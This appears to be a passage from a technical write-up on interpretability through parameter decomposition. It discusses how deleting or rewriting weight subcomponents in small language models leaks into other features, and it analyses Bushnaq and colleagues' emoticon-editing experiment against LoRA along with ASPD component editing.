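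Repeating the analysis for "The prince lost his crown" produced a graph of 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear in the graph for the princess sentence. When run on the princess sentence with only the six main subcomponents from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". The paper suggests that the male pronoun may be the default unless other information contradicts it. Running both sentences with the two large graphs combined would directly test whether the explanations are additive.

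### Deleting a component

In the running example, deleting P₁ to remove feature 1 also cuts feature 2's signal to 0.49 and its output from 0.69 to 0.18. The drop is this large because the model uses W twice, the second time as Wᵀ. Deleting P₁ from only the first use would leave a signal of 0.7 and an output of 0.39. The damage from a leak therefore depends on both the size of the leak and how many times the model uses the edited weights.

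Correct importance values would show the editor that feature 2 also depends on P₁. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of erasing some of a model's knowledge of biology by masking subcomponents that are important in biology texts but not elsewhere. If one of these subcomponents also helped with law, but the predictor did not mark it as important on legal texts, the edit would mask it and damage the model's predictions about law.

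### Rewriting the emoticon subcomponent

Bushnaq and colleagues tested an edit meant to make their four-layer language model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o", without changing its other predictions. Colons have many other uses, so a simple rule about colons would not work. In one MLP matrix in layer 2, they found six subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon but little or not at all to the same character elsewhere.

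They edited one of the six by replacing its writing direction. If the subcomponent is u vᵀ and û is the direction, scaled to length one, that raises the probability of "o", the new matrix is

W′ = W − (u + αû)vᵀ,

where α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign before αû is correct because this subcomponent's activation v·x is negative on emoticons, so the edit pushes the output toward "o".

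The edit had the intended effect. Bushnaq and colleagues measured its side effects by how far the edited model's predictions diverged from the original model's. They measured this on the 20 tokens on each side of every token where the subcomponent is important, and separately on all tokens in the dataset where it is not important.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a low-rank addition to a weight matrix. They trained the additions to make the model predict "o" at the same positions and to leave the surrounding predictions unchanged. With ten training examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the hand edit on the surrounding tokens but larger ones across the dataset. With 947 examples, its side effects were smaller on both measures. They call the investigation very preliminary and say they deliberately chose a task for which the model seemed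 to have a few dedicated subcomponents.

This comparison does not show that the subcomponent leaks. LoRA's training directly penalized side effects, while the hand edit had no such training. The paper contains no measurement that isolates leakage, and the side effects could have several causes:

- **Leakage.** The old weights may have done part of another computation, which the edit removed.
- **Weak activations.** The edit applies wherever v·x is not zero. A weak activation may have been harmless with the old writing direction but may raise the probability of "o" with the new one.
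- **The next layer.** The edited matrix is in layer 2, so layer 3 also processes the new signal and may react to it. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves.
- **Later tokens.** Attention can carry the change at an emoticon to the words that follow it.

Setting α to zero would help separate these causes, because the edit would then only delete the subcomponent. Any change on tokens where the subcomponent's importance is zero would suggest an unmarked leak or ordinary interference. One could also measure changes on tokens before and after an emoticon separately. The model processes text from left to right, so a change at the emoticon cannot affect predictions at earlier positions.

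Both measures have a further weakness. If the subcomponent had a secondary feature, and the predictor correctly marked the subcomponent as important on tokens with that feature, the measure for the whole dataset would exclude those tokens. The measure of success, which is the average probability of "o" on tokens where the subcomponent is active, would include them. Wrongly predicting "o" on unrelated text would then count in favor of the edit. Avoiding this would require identifying emoticons independently of the subcomponent.

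### Editing with ASPD components

Cao and colleagues describe ASPD's components as causally editable in models as large as Qwen-3-8B, and they set out to test localized weight editing among other claims. An edit's side effects are harder to trace to leakage in ASPD than in VPD, because subtracting a component from the real matrix also affects tokens on which the component's switch is off. ASPD's components also need not sum to the weights, so subtracting one may remove more or less than the matrix contains.

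One could separate these effects by removing the component in two ways. Switching it off within the decomposition affects only tokens on which it is normally on. Subtracting it from the real matrix can also change the output on tokens where it was already off, and those additional changes would come from applying the edit without the switch. If switching the component off also harmed predictions on texts without its main feature, this would be evidence that it served a secondary feature.
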